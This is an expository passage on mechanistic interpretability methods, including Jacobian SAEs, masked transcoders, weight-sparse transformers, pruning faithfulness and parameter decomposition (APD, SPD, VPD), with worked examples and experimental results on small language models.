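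In layer 15 of Pythia-410M, the new SAEs had far fewer large Jacobian elements than ordinary ones. At $\lambda = 0.5$, inserting their reconstructions into the model harmed its predictions only slightly more, and automatic descriptions of their entries were about as accurate. Stronger penalties damaged reconstruction, almost entirely in the output SAE, and Farnik and colleagues don't know why.

Jacobian elements measure only the effect of small changes, so an input entry with a near-zero element could conceivably still have a large effect when changed by more, but this turned out to be rare. Of 10,000 relationships between one input entry and one output entry in Pythia-70M, 88 percent were linear, and another 10 percent were linear above a threshold. In Pythia-410M, the researchers subtracted 1 from input entries whose median value was 2.5. The Jacobian predicted the size of the resulting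 change almost exactly for 97.7 percent of the pairs.

They also trained the SAEs on a model with random weights as a control. Heap and colleagues had found that ordinary SAEs do about equally well on random and trained models, but here the Jacobians were much sparser for the trained model, and the penalty produced a larger relative improvement there. This is good evidence that the method finds some structure that the model learned, although the penalty influences which dictionaries describe it.

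So far, the method has been applied to only one MLP at a time, and it leaves out attention. Its formula applies to the older type of MLP used in GPT-2 and Pythia, though Farnik and colleagues expect it to be easy to extend to gated MLPs.

The improvement was modest in an outside test. In *SCALAR*, Fillingham, Gordon and colleagues (2025) removed the weakest edges between two dictionaries and measured how much the model's predictions changed as fewer edges remained. On a small four-layer transformer, Jacobian SAEs scored 8.5 percent better overall than ordinary TopK SAEs, but they did worse in the first and last layers. The team tuned the penalty but suspects its setting was poor for the first layer.

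Fillingham and colleagues also tried sharing dictionary entries between layers. Ordinarily, each layer's SAE has its own dictionary, so a feature that persists in the residual stream may get several different entries in later layers. Their "Staircase" SAEs let each layer reuse all the entries of earlier layers and add new ones. This improved their measure by about 60 percent when they divided it by the number of possible edges. But reusing entries also creates more possible edges, and without that division, the score across the MLP blocks was worse in three of the four layers.

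The Jacobian penalty is also limited because it applies to one input at a time. In the example of animals and attributes, it would tend to favor the animals, which give the smaller graph for a single text. A dictionary trained this way can have sparse graphs for individual inputs without having a sparse global graph.

### Transcoders with missing connections

To make the global graph sparse, one can train dictionaries in which most pairs of entries have no connection on any input. One design uses cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs and SAEs for the attention outputs. Let $V$ contain the virtual weights from an earlier dictionary to a later one, and let $M$ be a mask of the same size made of zeros and ones. The entries of the later dictionary are then

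$$z_{\text{later}} = f\Big(\sum_{\text{earlier}} (M \odot V)\, z_{\text{earlier}}\Big),$$

where $f$ keeps only the largest values and the formula omits constants. Wherever $M$ is 0, the edge doesn't exist, so a researcher needs no threshold to decide which edges count.

A mask of zeros and ones has no useful gradient, because its values can only flip between 0 and 1. Training therefore stores a continuous number between 0 and 1 for each edge. The forward pass rounds this number, and the backward pass ignores the rounding. A penalty on the mask pushes the numbers toward 0.

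Each training step runs the dictionaries twice. In the ordinary run, their inputs are the model's real activations. In the sparse run, each entry receives only the contributions that the mask allows. The loss penalizes reconstruction error in both runs and disagreement between them, which makes the sparse run less likely to produce the right outputs through a different computation.

In tests on Pythia-70M, reconstruction improved as the number of connections per entry rose. But it remained clearly worse than that of ordinary dictionaries even when the mask allowed every connection, because each layer's errors feed into the next. Many entries also stopped activating, as they did to a lesser extent in ordinary dictionaries trained the same way.

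At about 100 connections per entry, many entries and edges made sense. For example, one entry responded to capitalized words after "of", but it had 169 incoming connections. The method's developer doubted that these graphs showed much more than the largest virtual weights between ordinary SAEs would, and expected obvious gains only below about 20 connections.

The masks also take a lot of memory. A mask between two dictionaries with 100,000 entries each has 10 billion elements, and a model with many layers needs a mask for every pair of dictionaries. The developer suggested first recording which entries are active together, then keeping about 1,000 candidate connections for each entry. The sparse run also copies the attention patterns from the original model, so the method does not explain them.

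This approach imposes sparsity on a replacement for the model, and the reconstruction error measures how much of the original is lost. It also has Bushnaq's problem. If a later entry depends only on whether the text mentions an animal, but the dictionary has separate entries for elephants, lizards, cats and other animals, the mask has to keep hundreds of edges. Adding an "animal" entry would reduce the number of edges, but the decoder would then count the same part of the activation twice. The developer cited Bushnaq's argument and considered grouping the split entries into one node by hand.

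### Transformers with few nonzero weights

If the network's own weights are sparse, no dictionary is necessary. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained such networks on Python code. They began training with all the weights and gradually reduced the number, setting all but the largest in every matrix to zero after each update. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 remained. They also allowed only about 1 in 4 neurons and other nodes to be active.

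Sparse weights give the coordinates of the residual stream a meaning they normally lack. Almost any rotation of the stream would fill the weight matrices with nonzero entries. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few coordinates, so training discourages neurons from spreading a concept over many coordinates.

The researchers then looked for the circuits behind 20 simple tasks. In each, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of code, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they learned a mask that selected a small set of nodes while holding the task loss to 0.15, or about 86 percent probability on the right answer. They fixed the nodes outside the circuit at their average values over the whole training distribution. This is stricter than using averages over the task's own examples, because averages over the whole distribution contain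 little information about the task.

Averaged over the tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as the circuits in an ordinary model with the same pretraining loss. Ablating only a task's circuit severely reduced the model's performance on that task.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive on any opening quotation mark. Another is positive on double marks and negative on single ones.
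2. In a later attention head, the first neuron's signal determines where the head attends, and the second neuron's signal is what the head copies.
3. The last token therefore receives the type of the opening mark, and the model predicts a matching one.

The circuit's two neurons and two attention channels have only 41 edges in total, 9 of them in the circuit, so a researcher might find the circuit by following edges, without first choosing a task. This looks harder for more complex behavior. In a circuit that counts brackets, the six main channels have 283 edges, and other components that the researchers left out of their description have another 1,217.

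The bracket circuit also allowed a test that doesn't rely on ablation. The model has to close a list with one bracket or two, depending on whether the list is nested. One attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all earlier tokens, and a later head compares that average with a threshold. If this account is right, the model should close some long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. Two open brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but among 40 tokens they give only 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 from one open bracket among 10.

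As predicted, the complete model failed on long nested lists, and an unmatched bracket in an earlier comment could make it close a flat list twice. Ordinary models of similar ability were vulnerable too. These predictions are better evidence for the explanation than the small number of edges, because they concern inputs that weren't used to find the circuit.

When sparse training sets more of a network's parameters to zero without changing their total number, the circuits get smaller but the predictions get worse. Making the model wider improves this trade-off, because the same number of nonzero weights can connect more nodes. But Gao and colleagues had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as ordinary ones of similar ability. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier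 model. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* describes the need to train a new model as a downside of the approach, which the researchers accept because the resulting circuits are so clean. A survey from November 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists the scale and the compute required as open problems.

Weight-sparse networks have one advantage over a single dictionary. Their channels don't have to add up to a given activation vector, so a network can have one channel for "elephant" and another for "size", and each circuit can read whichever it needs. Computing an animal's size may still take an edge from each of 1,000 animal channels, but the network can do this once, however many circuits then read the size channel.

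### Bridges to ordinary models

A sparse model explains an existing model only if the two compute in corresponding ways. Gao and colleagues therefore trained a sparse model together with "bridges" to an ordinary model whose weights stayed fixed. There is a bridge before each attention and MLP layer, made up of an encoder that converts the ordinary model's activations into the sparse model's and a linear decoder that converts them back.

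Even if the two models' activations match, the models may use them differently. The researchers therefore also ran hybrids, in which the computation begins in one model and crosses a bridge into the other, and trained them to make the same predictions as the ordinary model.

They tested the bridges by changing one channel in the sparse model and carrying the change across to the ordinary one. When they set the "quote type" channel to its value for a single mark, in a string that began with a double quotation mark, the ordinary model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. They also changed a channel that indicates whether a line of code should end in a colon, as a line beginning with "while" does. The ordinary model's predictions again moved in the right direction, but by less.

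These two cases, which the researchers call preliminary, suggest that a bridge can translate a variable, but they don't show that the ordinary model connects its variables through the same edges.

Bridges also bring back the problem of adding up features. A bridge works like an SAE whose entries are the sparse model's channels. If those channels include both "elephant" and "size", the decoder must divide the original activation between them. Changing the size channel would then have a weaker effect on the ordinary model, even if the sparse model had the right variables.

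### Can pruning invent a circuit?

The figure of 16 depends on the pruned circuits reflecting what the model does. Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the experiment with models trained on simple stories. Sparse models had smaller circuits on two of three tasks, and some had slightly smaller circuits on the third. But several signs suggested that the circuits differed from the models' real computations.

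One task was to continue a sentence about a named person with "he" or "she", and the pruned circuit for it had about 10 nodes. Drori then replaced the correct answers with nonsensical ones, "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. There was no reason for the model to contain a circuit for this task, but pruning still found one with about 30 nodes and over 95 percent accuracy.

Some nodes also changed their roles. In the original model, the attention head for the pronoun task attended strongly to the name. In one pruned version, the head attended equally to every token, so the circuit no longer had a step that selects the name. The head still worked because the remaining nodes were active almost only on names.

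Drori also ran pruning 100 times on a task with two names, where the pronoun should match the first. The two people always had different genders in the examples used for pruning, so a circuit could also succeed by predicting the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the 77 successful circuits failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, although the original model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 percent on such sentences.

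A commenter who works on decomposing weights offers an explanation. Suppose three nodes add 4, −3 and 1 to a word's score, for a total of 2. Removing only the −3 raises the score to 5, while removing only the 4 lowers it to −2. With thousands of nodes, a search over which ones to remove can produce almost any answer. The commenter suggests ablating random subsets of the nodes outside the circuit, or subsets chosen to do damage. If those nodes don't matter, the circuit should work whichever of them are missing.

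Drori set the nodes outside the circuit to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues set them to their average values. Drori suspects that using averages would have given more faithful circuits, but the circuits would also have been larger, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The results show that the original comparison needs repeating with a stricter test, but given these differences they don't refute it. They also don't count against sparse training itself, because the fault lies in the pruning. Drori expects per-input transcoder graphs to be less vulnerable to this fault, because their pruning doesn't search directly for the lowest task loss.

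Researchers can avoid pruning by examining single weights over all kinds of text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one nonzero MLP weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as near verbs of speaking. The researchers tested the rule on new text by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, which should repair most of the damage, and then only where it didn't apply, which should repair little.

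By the strictest measure, 15 percent of the nonzero weights in a model from Gao and colleagues and 9.6 percent in Drori's sparse model had a reliable rule, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. Sparse training thus makes weights easier to understand even when no task is chosen, but most of the nonzero weights still have no simple description. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

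Building sparse activations into a network's design can also produce small circuits. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a model on children's stories. Each of its MLPs has 8,192 neurons, of which only 8 can be active on a token. Circuits for single predictions typically needed 12 neurons. This count leaves out edges, so these circuits aren't directly comparable with those of Gao and colleagues.

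The same model is a useful test for learned dictionaries, because its neurons are a known set of variables. The researchers gave a transcoder and an SAE the right number of total and active entries. The closest transcoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the neurons' output vectors, compared with 0.47 for the SAE. Training on the MLP's computation helped, but even the transcoder recovered the variables only approximately.

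### Sparse factors for an existing network

A 2026 method tries to add sparse edges after ordinary training. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, approximate each weight matrix as a product of two sparse ones:

$$W \approx AB$$

Each column of $A$ and the matching row of $B$ form a new node, which reads a few coordinates of the matrix's input and writes to a few coordinates of its output. The method chooses $A$ and $B$ to preserve the matrix's output on a small sample of text while keeping the number of nonzero entries within a fixed limit.

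The researchers replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small this way. The combined errors raised the loss to 3.90, but further training of the remaining entries reduced it to 3.44. A model trained from the start with the same number of nonzero weights reached 3.45 after seeing about 140 times as much text. On two of four tasks, the two models had circuits of similar size. On the other two, ablating the factored model's circuits did harm, but ablating the sparsely trained model's circuits did almost none.

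The comparison covers only mild sparsity. Both models kept about a third of the original number of weights, far more than the 1 in 1,000 in Gao and colleagues' sparsest models. It might be much harder to make an existing network that sparse.

Yan and colleagues also replaced single matrices in larger models, up to one with 27 billion parameters. The resulting circuits had fewer edges than transcoder circuits at equal loss. To check whether factoring alone explained this, they tried exact factorizations with dense factors, which needed more edges.

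However, each edge in these counts connects a node to a coordinate of the matrix's input or output, and the residual stream's coordinates are largely arbitrary. Rotating the stream would give the same nodes many more edges. The method therefore finds nodes with few connections to the model's existing coordinates, which may not be the variables its circuits read.

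## Taking the variables from the weights

Like the factoring of Yan and colleagues, parameter decomposition splits each weight matrix into simple pieces. But it judges a piece by whether the network needs it on a given input, which doesn't depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. The method approximates a matrix $W$ as a sum:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

Each term is a rank-one matrix, called a parameter subcomponent. It takes the dot product of the activation vector $x$ with the direction $V_c$ and outputs the direction $U_c$ scaled by that number, $V_c \cdot x$. These subcomponents become the nodes of the graph, and a researcher can identify the network's variables from their directions.

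### Overlapping variables in one matrix

Bushnaq's example of animals and attributes shows why this could help. In the version with four animals, one circuit reads the bear direction, $(0.8, 0.6)$, and another reads size, $(1, 0)$. Suppose both get their input from the same weight matrix, which has one row for each circuit:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

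When the bear is present, the first piece reads 1 and the second reads 0.8, the values the circuits use. A dictionary with both directions had to halve these values because its entries must add up to the activation. The pieces only have to add up to the weights, so any number of them can read the same activation without dividing it.

A matrix can also be split into more pieces than its rank. In the full example, 110 circuits read from 50 dimensions, and each circuit could have its own piece. But the same matrix has many other decompositions, so the method needs a way to choose among them.

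### From APD to VPD

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first version, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), in early 2025. Each APD component spans the whole network. For every input, the method estimates the components' importance from gradients, keeps a fixed number of the most important ones, and trains them to reproduce the network's output. This takes a lot of memory, because each component is as large as the network, and the researcher has to guess how many components an input needs. Later that year, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD; Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced the components with rank-one pieces of single matrices, and the gradient estimates with random ablations. On a toy model that stores five features in two dimensions, SPD recovered the right directions at almost exactly the right lengths, while APD's were about 10 percent too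 short. On another toy model, APD split the output matrix into about 100 components, but SPD found a single 50-dimensional block. Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey attribute APD's result to a poor guess for the number of components.

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the method to a small language model. Their version, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), has four aims:

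- The pieces sum to the network's weights.
- The network needs as few pieces as possible on any input.
- The needed pieces give the right output whichever of the other pieces are present.
- Each piece is as simple as possible.

A second neural network, trained alongside the pieces, uses the model's activations to predict the causal importance $g_{t,c}$ of each piece $c$ at each token $t$. This importance ranges from 0, meaning that any part of the piece could be removed without changing the output, to 1, meaning that removing the piece would change the output.

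VPD tests these predictions with ablation masks. It multiplies each piece by a number $m_{t,c}$, which can lie anywhere between $g_{t,c}$ and 1:

$$W'_t = \sum_c m_{t,c}\, U_c V_c^{\top} + m_{t,\Delta}\,\Delta$$

A piece with an importance of 1 always keeps its full strength, one with an importance of 0.3 can lose up to 70 percent of it, and one with an importance of 0 can lose all of it. The matrix $\Delta$ is what remains of $W$ after subtracting the pieces. Its importance is always 0, so the output shouldn't depend on it.

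Some of the masks are random, and a search adjusts the others, which are adversarial, step by step to damage the output as much as possible. Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms.

| Loss term | What it penalizes | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial reconstruction | Changes in the output under the worst masks the search finds | Right output with any combination |
| Stochastic reconstruction | Changes in the output under random masks | Right output with any combination |
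| Importance minimality | High causal importance | Few needed pieces |
| Frequency minimality | Pieces that many tokens need | Simple pieces |
| Size of the remainder | Large entries in $\Delta$ | Pieces that sum to the weights |

The two minimality terms, for a batch of $N$ tokens and a positive constant $p$, are

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c} |g_{t,c}|^p \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t,c} |g_{t,c}|^p \log_2\Big(1 + \sum_{t'} |g_{t',c}|^p\Big)$$

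The frequency term is meant to discourage a single rank-one piece from combining unrelated circuits. Two pieces that write to the same direction $U$ can merge because their sum, $U(V_1 + V_2)^{\top}$, also has rank one. Suppose four tokens in a batch need the first piece and four others need the second. Their importance values add up to 8 whether or not the pieces merge, but the sum in the frequency term is $8 \log_2 9 \approx 25$ if they merge and $8 \log_2 5 \approx 19$ if they don't, so the term favors keeping them apart. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of such mergers, usually of two circuits, in some decompositions, and aren't confident that this penalty is the best remedy.

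### Why any combination must be removable

A decomposition that doesn't describe the network at all can still pass the easier test of removing all the unneeded pieces at once and checking the output. Bushnaq and colleagues imagine one that works as a lookup table. It has a separate piece for every training example, tuned to produce the right output on that example, and only that piece is marked as needed there. One further piece could subtract the excess, so that all the pieces still sum to the original weights.

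The size circuit shows the same problem on a small scale. Suppose we replace its piece with four, one for each animal. Each piece reads along its animal's direction and writes that animal's size. On a text about the bear, the bear piece reads 1 and writes 0.8, the right input for the circuit. The frog piece reads $-1$ and multiplies it by the frog's size, $-0.8$, so it writes another 0.8. If both pieces are at full strength, the circuit receives 1.6, and if the frog piece is at half strength, it receives 1.2. The circuit gets the right input only if the frog piece is removed completely, so VPD can't count that piece as unneeded.

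Halving all four pieces would make them sum to the original size piece, but a text about the bear would then need both the bear piece and the frog piece, while the original decomposition needs only one piece for size. Splitting the size piece therefore has no advantage under this method.

Feature splitting in dictionaries has no such check. When the researchers ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of available pieces, the number in use stayed between about 6,500 and 7,000, and sparsity and reconstruction hardly changed. For transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

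The rule about combinations should also help researchers build a global graph from per-input graphs. If the set of pieces $S_1$ explains the output on one text and $S_2$ explains it on another, the union of the two sets should still give the right output on both. Researchers could then merge explanations of single texts into an account of a whole behavior, but only if the pieces can be removed in the combinations that come up.

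### A language model in 10,000 pieces

The model that Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed has four layers and 67 million parameters. They did not decompose the token embeddings, which hold all but 28 million of those parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces for the model's 24 weight matrices, and 9,972 were in use at the end of training. The model needed an average of 205 of these per token, or about 2 percent. Of the 205, 19 were in the second layer and 92 in the last.

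The next table gives the prediction loss when the pieces replace the original weights, without the remainder $\Delta$.

| Pieces present | Prediction loss | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All pieces at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only pieces with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

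With only the needed pieces, the model predicts text no better than it did after about an eighth of its training, although the losses look close. With an SAE replacing a single layer, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its compute, so a similar figure for a whole network is respectable. But the two models are very different, and the comparison assumes that they used their training compute about equally efficiently.

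In a more useful comparison, on the same model, the researchers replaced all four MLPs with VPD pieces, ordinary transcoders or cross-layer transcoders. At the same sparsity, VPD raised the prediction loss least, whether they measured sparsity by active pieces per matrix, active pieces per MLP or the number of parameters in the active pieces. But they had trained VPD on the model's output and the transcoders on each layer's activations, which puts transcoders at a disadvantage in a test of output. When they matched the training objectives, VPD's advantage disappeared, though VPD was still less sensitive to a mismatch between the training and testing objectives.

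The pieces were also about as easy to interpret as transcoder features. In this test, a language model had to pick out the one text that doesn't activate a piece from several that do. VPD pieces scored better than features from transcoders trained on the output, and about as well as features from layer-by-layer transcoders if the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1. The case for VPD therefore rests more on the stable number of pieces and the kind of node it allows than on sparsity, where it has no clear advantage.

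### Stronger adversaries

The decomposition doesn't fully satisfy its own rule about combinations, because some combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces can ruin the model's output. When the researchers let the adversarial search run longer, the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those under the worst masks it found rose from 0.83 after 20 steps to 3.8 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. Setting all the weight matrices to zero gives a divergence of about 67.

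Complete robustness may be too strict a requirement, because an adversary can exploit interference. Suppose 1,000 unneeded pieces each add 0.01 or $-0.01$ to some later value, with random signs. Together they typically change it by about 0.3. An adversary that keeps only the positive ones changes it by about 5. To be robust to this, a decomposition would have to count many of these pieces as needed, even though they hardly matter on ordinary runs.

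Bushnaq and colleagues are not sure how much robustness is enough. They suggest asking which ablations a researcher would realistically want to perform, and over which texts. They also don't know whether this decomposition is robust enough for researchers to combine explanations of single texts into a global one. They suspect that a better search during training would improve it considerably.

### Graphs of pieces

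To draw a per-input graph, the researchers compute the edge from a source piece $s$ to a target piece $t$ as

$$\text{attr}(s \to t) = \left(\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial a_s}\right)^{*} a_s\, g_s$$

where $a = V \cdot x$ is what a piece reads. The star means that they block gradients through all other pieces, so the edge measures only the direct effect. Multiplying by $g_s$ leaves out pieces that the model doesn't need.

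One graph explains why the model predicts "her" after "The princess lost". The researchers froze the pieces and learned new importance values for this prediction, once using adversarial masks and once using the importance values themselves as masks.

| Pruning method | Pieces in the graph | Probability of "her" with importance values as masks | Probability of "her" with adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|
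| With an adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |
| Without an adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |

The original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. The six-piece graph is easy to read. Four pieces form a path that carries the princess's gender from "princess" to "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other two form a path that detects the verb and makes a pronoun more likely. These two paths are also the strongest in the larger graph. Removing one piece of the first path from the original model changes its top prediction to "his".

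However, the six pieces are far from the whole mechanism. They don't suppress the paths that lead to other words, so they produce "her" only if everything else is absent. Random masks were too weak to reveal this, and pruning with them gave a graph of 14 pieces that also failed under an adversary.

A second example compares the graph with the original model more directly. Given "<u,v", the model predicts ">" with a probability of 0.547. Removing the relevant attention outputs of the second layer from the model reduces this to 0.015. Removing them from a 158-piece graph reduces the probability to 0.021 under adversarial masks. With the importance values as masks, the probability stays at about 1, so a researcher using that test would conclude that the layer is irrelevant.

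Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects most methods that search for circuits by masking nodes without an adversary. Drori's results with weight-sparse models suggest the same. This is a serious difficulty for circuit sparsity as a criterion, because a stricter ablation made the circuit for "her" 25 times larger with the same set of nodes. The right size is also uncertain. The 150-piece graph still omits something, because its probability under attack is lower than the original model's, but it may also contain pieces that matter only in combinations an adversary would choose.

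The graphs show how strongly one piece influenced another on one text, but not the function that connects them, so nobody can compute the model's output from the graph alone. Gradients also tend to underestimate a piece's effect where an attention pattern is saturated.

### Attention and circuits that are always active

Transcoder graphs freeze the attention patterns and so can't explain them. Because parameter decomposition applies to any weight matrix, it can split the attention score between two tokens into a sum over pairs of pieces, one from the query matrix and one from the key matrix. Each pair contributes

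$$\left(V_{Q} \cdot x_{\text{current}}\right)\left(U_{Q}^{\top} R_{\tau}\, U_{K}\right)\left(V_{K} \cdot x_{\text{earlier}}\right)$$

where $R_{\tau}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance $\tau$ between the tokens.

In the second layer, one query piece and one key piece make the model attend to recent tokens. The pair works across several attention heads, most strongly in one. When the researchers removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in all the heads that had it, while removing other query pieces made little difference. The same query piece also pairs with a key piece for punctuation, brackets and line breaks, and this second pair directs attention to the last boundary in the text. The graph explicitly shows the query piece as one node in two circuits.

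VPD's losses reward pieces that few tokens need, but it also found two pieces that almost every token needs. The query piece for recent tokens is needed on 96.7 percent of tokens and its partner on 99.8 percent. This partly eases the worry that the method might miss circuits that are active almost all the time. One reader of the work suggested that the circuits that matter most for safety, such as those for deception or for steering toward a goal, could be of this kind.

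Separating several such circuits in the same matrix is harder. If every token needs both of two pieces, replacing them with two mixtures that have the same sum still leaves two pieces per token. If 10 percent of tokens don't need the second piece, the correct pieces average 1.9 per token and the mixtures still average 2, so minimizing the number of pieces per token favors the correct ones. This advantage shrinks as the second piece approaches constant use. The method's developers expect it to work in principle as long as the circuits aren't active on every token, but don't know whether training would succeed in practice.

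### Editing and targeted decomposition

If a piece's directions are the model's variables, changing what it writes should have a predictable effect. Bushnaq and colleagues found a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but not to ordinary colons. They changed its write direction to promote the letter "o", and the model began to complete emoticons as surprised faces. Fine-tuning the same matrix on 947 examples achieved this with fewer side effects than the edit. With only 10 examples, fine-tuning had fewer side effects than the edit near the emoticons but more in text at large. The researchers chose this task because a few pieces seemed devoted to it, so the result shows only that such an edit is possible.

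*Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) proposes a useful control for such edits. The test removes the pieces with the strongest effect on a chosen feature, measures how much that feature changes relative to others, and compares the result with removing the same number of random pieces. But the features are SAE entries, so the test again depends on a dictionary.

Decomposing a whole model takes a lot of compute. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) decomposes only the parts that process a chosen set of texts. On those texts, an adversary can remove the remainder $\Delta$, so the pieces must be able to do all the computation without it. On ordinary text, $\Delta$ always stays in place and does the rest of the computation. Without the ordinary text, the pieces would be arbitrary in any direction that the chosen texts don't use, and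 removing them would damage the model's behavior on other text.

Applying this to the code language CSS in the same 67-million-parameter model took about 7 percent of the compute of the full decomposition and gave 1,638 pieces. A model made of only these pieces predicted CSS roughly as the original does, with a divergence of about 0.6, but failed on every other language tested. For English, it mostly predicted "the".

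A second experiment used a 12-layer model and just two prompts, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which Python programmers complete with "np" and "pd". Removing the pieces specific to one prompt erased that completion and had almost no effect on other text. The researchers then picked two pairs of pieces and swapped the write directions within each pair, which made the model complete "numpy" with "pd" and "pandas" with "np". Training never rewarded swaps and the researchers tried no other pairs, so this is good evidence that the pieces carry the associations, although short memorized phrases are an easy case.

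The nodes also depend on the texts chosen for the decomposition. In the smaller model, targeting the same two prompts gave 77 pieces, while the full decomposition uses at least 1,708 on them. The targeted method can merge pieces that are always active together on the chosen texts. The full decomposition also varies with the random seed. When pieces from two runs with different seeds were matched to their closest counterparts, the average cosine similarity was about 0.5 in both read and write directions. Some of this variation is harmless, because a mechanism with several dimensions can split into rank-one pieces in many ways, but some of it probably reflects incomplete training.

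The penalty on importance can also leave out backup mechanisms, so a graph can withstand an adversary and still be incomplete. If either of two mechanisms is enough to produce the right output, the penalty favors keeping one and treating the other as unneeded. Vigouroux and Sharkey confirmed this in a toy model trained to copy a number in two separate ways, and found preliminary signs of it in the CSS pieces.

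### The missing test

None of these experiments uses a network in which two kinds of circuit read the same subspace, as in the example of animals and attributes. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* argues that the direction for Einstein in an SAE points partly toward physics because the network applies physics-related mechanisms to it. This argument fits the example well, but the paper's toy models don't test it.

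The closest case is a toy model in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). The model stores five features in a plane, and an identity matrix then passes the plane on unchanged. SPD could use up to 20 pieces per matrix, but found five for the first matrix, one per feature, and two for the identity matrix. The method can therefore describe the same plane as five directions in one matrix and as a two-dimensional whole in another. A single matrix that serves both kinds of circuit is a harder case.

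The penalty on importance would favor the right choice, which is to give each circuit its own piece, because that uses the fewest pieces. Take a text about an elephant in which all 10 attribute circuits matter. If each circuit has its own piece, the text needs 11 pieces. If the pieces read attributes, it needs 50. If they read animals, it needs hundreds. Each animal's piece can have only about a twentieth of its full strength, because 1,000 random directions cover 50 dimensions 20 times over, so other animals' pieces have to supply about 95 percent of the input.

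With only four animals, it favors the wrong one. The matrix for the bear and size circuits also equals

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0.8 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 0.6 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \end{pmatrix}$$

These pieces read along "bear" and "pig". The table shows how many pieces each text needs, if the size circuit matters for every animal.

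| Read directions | Bear | Pig | Frog | Hamster | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bear and size | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Bear and pig | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The second choice needs fewer pieces, although no circuit takes "pig" as input and the size circuit gets its input from two places. It works because every animal lies along one of two perpendicular directions, whereas 1,000 animals can't all be perpendicular to each other in 50 dimensions. A real model could be somewhere in between, with a few common animals that are nearly perpendicular.

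Circuits that are always active together are also a problem in the full example. If every text about an animal needs all 10 attribute circuits, the method can mix their pieces freely, and none of them has to read size alone. It can separate size from furriness only if some texts need one without the other, for example if furriness matters only when someone in the text has allergies.
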